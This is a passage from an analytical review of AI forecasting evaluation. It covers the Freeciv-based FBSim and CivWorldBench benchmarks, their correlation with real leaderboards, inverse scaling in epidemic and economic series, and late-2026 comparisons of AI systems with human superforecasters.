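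Scores on the reading checks, which are questions about turn 60 that require no forecasting, also correlate with the capability index. Their correlation is 0.55, higher than the forecasts' 0.48. A benchmark can therefore rank models by general ability without measuring anything specific to forecasting.

The comparison also covers only yes-or-no answers. The result might differ for numerical forecasts, since more capable models tended to do worse on them at long horizons.

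### Why similar rankings don't show similar calibration

Even a perfect correlation between two sets of scores would provide little evidence about calibration. Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions and always assign 80% probability to the answer they pick.

| Model | Right in games | Brier score in games | Right on real events | Brier score on real events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.22 | 90% | 0.10 |
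| B | 65% | 0.25 | 85% | 0.13 |
| C | 60% | 0.28 | 80% | 0.16 |

The three models rank in the same order in games and on real events, so the rank correlation is +1. But all three are overconfident in games, while on real events C is calibrated and the other two are too cautious. Model A forecasts real events best, although it is the worst calibrated of the three. If researchers lowered A's 80% forecasts to 70% because it was overconfident in games, its Brier score on real events would worsen from 0.10 to 0.13.

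Researchers would need reliability tables for the same models on both simulated and real questions to find out whether calibration carries over. They could also fit a correction on games and test it on real events. Lee and colleagues plot the calibration of their nine selected models in FBSim, but their comparison with ForecastBench uses only Brier scores.

### CivWorldBench

Li and colleagues published CivWorldBench, the second Freeciv benchmark, in October 2026, and compared its scores with several real forecasting leaderboards. The benchmark tests three abilities separately: forecasting what will happen, inferring hidden facts about the world, and predicting what an edit to the game will change.

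The questions about hidden facts have no close equivalent in real forecasting benchmarks, because nobody can look up how aggressive a real government is. A model ranks civilizations by aggression, expansion, interest in trade and preference for building. It also judges whether disasters are rare or frequent, and whether city growth and research take few or many resources. The correct answers are settings in the saved game, so a program can mark the model's responses.

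An overall index combines the three abilities. On this index, 0 is the score of a set of simple reference methods, such as extending the trend, and 100 is the estimated best achievable result. Claude Opus 5 scored highest of the eleven main models with 29.5, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 27.7, and gpt-oss-120b scored lowest with −3.9. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51.2 when given calculation tools and a manual that combined the game's rules with patterns from 447 other worlds.

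Most of that improvement came from hidden facts and edits. In the standard worlds, GPT-5.6 Sol identified the hidden rules correctly 50% of the time without help and 70% with help. Always choosing the most common answer would have been right 40% of the time. With help, its numerical forecasts were about as good as GLM-5.3's without help. If a model knows far more about economies or elections than about Freeciv, its results in the game will understate its ability on real questions.

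Models that forecast well were not always good at judging the other players' traits. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 made the best numerical forecasts but did no better than guessing when asked which of two civilizations had more of a trait. GPT-5.6 Sol did best on this task, at 56%, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, because behaviour reveals so little about temperament.

The benchmark also includes a limited test of transfer within Freeciv. When Li and colleagues varied the rules, map sizes and skill of the computer players, Claude Opus 5 still removed about 33% of the trend's error, as it had in the standard worlds, while Gemma 4 31B's share fell from 21% to 13%. The share fell more when the models were shown only what one civilization could see, from 37% to 12% for GLM-5.3, from 34% to 22% for Kimi K3 and from 33% to 19% for Opus 5. The restricted version includes only questions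 about civilizations that the viewer has met, so part of the drop may come from the different questions. But real forecasters usually have a restricted view too, so these lower figures are more relevant to them.

### How well CivWorldBench predicts real forecasting

Li and colleagues found correlations of 0.79 to 0.95 between their overall index and scores on real forecasting leaderboards, but each comparison covered only four to six models. When they pooled the comparisons, which involve ten different models, the correlation was 0.73 (p = 0.009). The evidence for some link between the game and real forecasting is therefore quite good.

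Li and colleagues also conclude that the game's index tracks real forecasting more closely than it tracks general capability, because its correlation with the Artificial Analysis capability index is 0.76. That comparison doesn't show which of the two indexes better predicts the same models' real forecasting scores, but the paper's appendix reports how well each one predicts them.

| Real leaderboard | Models | Correlation with CivWorldBench | Correlation with general capability |
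|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, main ranking | 4 | 0.86 to 0.88 | 0.99 |
| ForecastBench, early ranking | 4 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Metaculus FutureEval | 5 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Prophet Arena | 3 | 0.51 | −0.65 |

General capability is a better predictor than the game in three of the four rows, and the fourth row includes only three models. The differences are small and the samples tiny, so this doesn't prove that the capability index is better, but there is no good evidence that the game improves on predictions made from the index alone.

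One weak model can produce a high correlation in samples this small. In ForecastBench's main ranking, Gemma 4 31B scored 61.5 and the other three models scored between 65.4 and 66.3. Without Gemma, the correlation with CivWorldBench could be as low as 0.46. Most of the original correlation came from Gemma doing badly on both benchmarks.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the capability index also predicts these leaderboards, and they rely partly on separate results for each ability. Scores for inferring hidden traits, for example, are almost uncorrelated with general capability. This suggests that those questions measure something other than general capability, but not that what they measure helps with real forecasts.

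Li and colleagues also tested whether the models' advice was useful. A fixed model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, played Freeciv and revised its plans after advice from other models. In 36 worlds, they ran each plan four times for 20 turns. Plans that used advice from GPT-5.6 Sol ended 1.4 points ahead of plans the player had revised alone, and plans that used advice from Claude Opus 5 ended 1.3 points ahead. Plans that used advice from Kimi K3 ended 0.7 points behind, although Kimi K3 was the better forecaster of quantities.

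In one game, the player treated a conditional chance of losing a city as a certainty. Opus 5 pointed out the mistake and recommended spending the remaining gold on one fortified defender, which saved two cities. In another game, GPT-5.6 Sol advised raising taxes to pay for defences against an attack that never came. The higher taxes slowed research.

Forecasting skill alone may therefore be a poor guide to who gives useful advice. The evidence is weak because it comes from only four advisers, and the gains over full-length games could be due to chance.

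### Whether the pattern appears in real data

Merrill and colleagues looked for inverse scaling in real series, using the same method they had used for their generated epidemics. The numbers again had no labels. A negative correlation means that more capable models have worse CRPS.

| Data | Series | How far ahead | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases | 60 countries | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 |
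| US house prices | 19 metropolitan areas | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Hyperinflation | 12 episodes | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |
| Measles in US states | 1,339 outbreaks | 16 weeks | −0.42 |
| Influenza in US regions, recent seasons | 50 seasonal series | Several horizons | +0.14 |

The COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series were chosen because a reversal had already occurred in each. The house-price history, for instance, stops in December 2005, shortly before the crash. This is a reasonable way to test whether the failure can happen outside a simulation, but it can't show how often it happens. If growth continues in nine cases out of ten, a forecaster who expects it to continue may do well overall but badly on a test that includes only the cases where it stops.

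Counting the series also overstates the evidence, because all 19 metropolitan areas went through the same national housing boom and the 60 countries went through the same pandemic. Merrill and colleagues treat the housing and hyperinflation results only as evidence of direction.

The strongest test on real data used measles outbreaks. Merrill and colleagues included every state and season from 1928 to 1962 that had enough data, stopping before the first vaccine in 1963, and did not select outbreaks by severity. The models received 12 weeks of case counts, starting at the late-summer low point. More capable models did better at forecasting two weeks ahead (+0.64), but their advantage had disappeared by eight weeks, and by 12 weeks they did worse.

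Even this sample does not represent growth in general. A measles season normally rises and then falls, so a reversal nearly always follows a window that starts at the low point. The test measures how models perform when growth is going to stop, in both mild and severe seasons.

The measles correlation also depends on the three versions of Mistral Large, older models that forecast measles unusually well for their capability. Without them, the correlation at 16 weeks weakens from about −0.40 to −0.20 and is no longer significant.

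The typical forecast was also much too low, and a few were enormously too high, which the correlation doesn't show. At 16 weeks, only 21% of outcomes fell below the p90, when 90% should have. At 20 weeks, five models had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases. A health department that relied on such forecasts would usually prepare for too few cases and occasionally for an impossible number. More capable models came closer to the correct coverage at the p90 but had larger losses there, as they did in FBSim.

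The pattern did not appear in the influenza data. In recent data from ten US regions over five seasons, the correlation was slightly positive, which could easily be chance. A second test used only explosive influenza years between 1919 and 1951 and found a correlation of +0.22, but with seven models that is very weak evidence.

Before testing either disease, Merrill and colleagues had said that faster-than-linear growth that may reverse causes the effect. They therefore see its absence in influenza as evidence that disease data alone don't produce it. They think it was absent because influenza rises less, since even the most explosive years had a median overshoot of only about three times. That is plausible, but influenza also spreads exponentially at first, so the effect seems to require growth that is large as well as accelerating. Their original description of the cause doesn't mention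 the size of the growth.

### What happens when models know the subject

People forecasting a real epidemic know that it is an epidemic, so tests with unlabelled numbers could exaggerate the problem. Merrill and colleagues tested warning the models that the trend might not continue. The warning did not help on COVID-19, where the correlation went from −0.54 to −0.60, and barely changed the result for hyperinflation, where it went from −0.59 to −0.50. It helped more on house prices, where the correlation weakened from −0.67 to −0.26.

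Naming the subject had a larger effect, though not everywhere.

| Data | Change in the correlation after naming the subject |
|---|---|
| COVID-19 | +0.88 |
| US house prices | +0.86 |
| Measles | +0.36 |
| Generated epidemics | +0.24 |
| Hyperinflation | 0.00 |

On COVID-19, the correlation changed from −0.49 to +0.39, so more capable models went from forecasting worse than less capable ones to forecasting better. But the prompt gave the country and the start date, so the improvement may come as much from memorized data about the pandemic as from modeling how epidemics spread.

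A separate measles test gives cleaner evidence that general knowledge helps. Merrill and colleagues added one sentence saying the series showed a communicable disease in a population, without naming the disease, place or year. Among the 23 models with nearly complete results, the correlation weakened from −0.50 to −0.08 at 20 weeks and from −0.45 to −0.27 at 16 weeks.

Hyperinflation is the hardest case to explain, because the models could identify the crises. Merrill and colleagues asked four models what was happening in the country's economy during each of the 12 episodes, and 46 of the 48 answers identified the crisis. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo identified all 12. Both misses were about Indonesia from 1993 to 1997, where the models accurately described the boom before the currency collapse.

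However, a model could know that a country had hyperinflation without knowing when it ended. The questions covered the period the models had been shown, not the months they had to forecast. Naming the subject may also have helped even though the correlation didn't change. If naming it had halved every model's error, the models' ranking and the correlation would have stayed the same.

### The human pilot

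Testing people on the simulated questions could also help to settle whether skill at forecasting them transfers to real events. If people with excellent records on real events beat novices at forecasting Freeciv, the two tasks would seem to share a skill. If they did no better than novices, that would be evidence against a shared skill.

The small FBSim pilot can't show whether the results hold for real forecasts. Its ten participants did no better than if they had spread probability evenly over the bins, but they came from the general population, and Lee and colleagues describe the task as cognitively demanding. The pilot doesn't show that people are unable to forecast Freeciv, or that models are better at it. The models answered a much larger set of questions and gave quantiles instead of filling in bins, so their scores are not directly comparable with the participants' scores.

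### AI forecasters on real questions in late 2026

The best AI systems now forecast ordinary real-world questions about as well as top human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Cassi AI's system ranked highest, with a one-sided p-value of 0.41 for the hypothesis that it is exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

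This came a little earlier than expected. A previous analysis, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, found superforecasters still ahead by 0.017 Brier points and projected from the trend that models would reach parity in November 2026, with an interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and answered none of the same questions as the latest models, so the Forecasting Research Institute compares them indirectly, by adjusting the scores for the difficulty of the questions. It says that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

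Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, raises further objections in *Not So Fast*. It says some of the "market" questions are easy to settle from sports or climate records, unlike the novel geopolitical problems that its clients bring. It also suspects that AI systems may be copying market prices, citing an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but forecasts that mostly repeat the market's price would indeed reveal little about a system's own judgment.

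Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments avoid the problem of old human forecasts, because people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, so two equally good teams would very often differ by at least this much.

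| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer p-value implies a standard error of about 3 points, so either team could be ahead by about 6. For spring, Metaculus gives a 95% interval from −4.87 to +2.37. These results don't establish that the teams are exactly equal, but the bots have clearly improved a lot since mid-2025.

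The result also applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. Still, opinion among forecasters is shifting. De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI forecasters are now close to human performance, after arguing a year earlier that they could not compete. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company whose system came third in the spring Metaculus Cup.

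These systems have advantages that the models in FBSim lack. ForecastBench lets teams use search, extra training and combinations of models. Cassi's system generates its own sub-questions, looks up recent information and combines forecasts from several models, so its record is weak evidence of how one unaided model would do with a fixed report.

The real tournaments also leave out most of what the simulations test. They mainly concern the near future. The spring FutureEval series had 297 scored questions, which Metaculus expected to settle between January and May 2026. A new system can appear in ForecastBench's main ranking 50 days after its developers submit it. If AI systems match people at forecasting weeks or months ahead, that doesn't show they would match them at forecasting several years ahead.

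These rankings also don't measure whether a system can predict the effects of a policy, because nobody can ordinarily score such forecasts against real events. A system could therefore perform as well as superforecasters on both leaderboards and still have the weakness that Li and colleagues found in predicting edits to a game.

ForecastBench scores forecasts of an event's probability, so it also doesn't detect most errors in the tails. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add quantile questions in autumn 2026. If it scores them with CRPS, the results could show whether the most capable systems make such errors on questions that nobody selected for a reversal.
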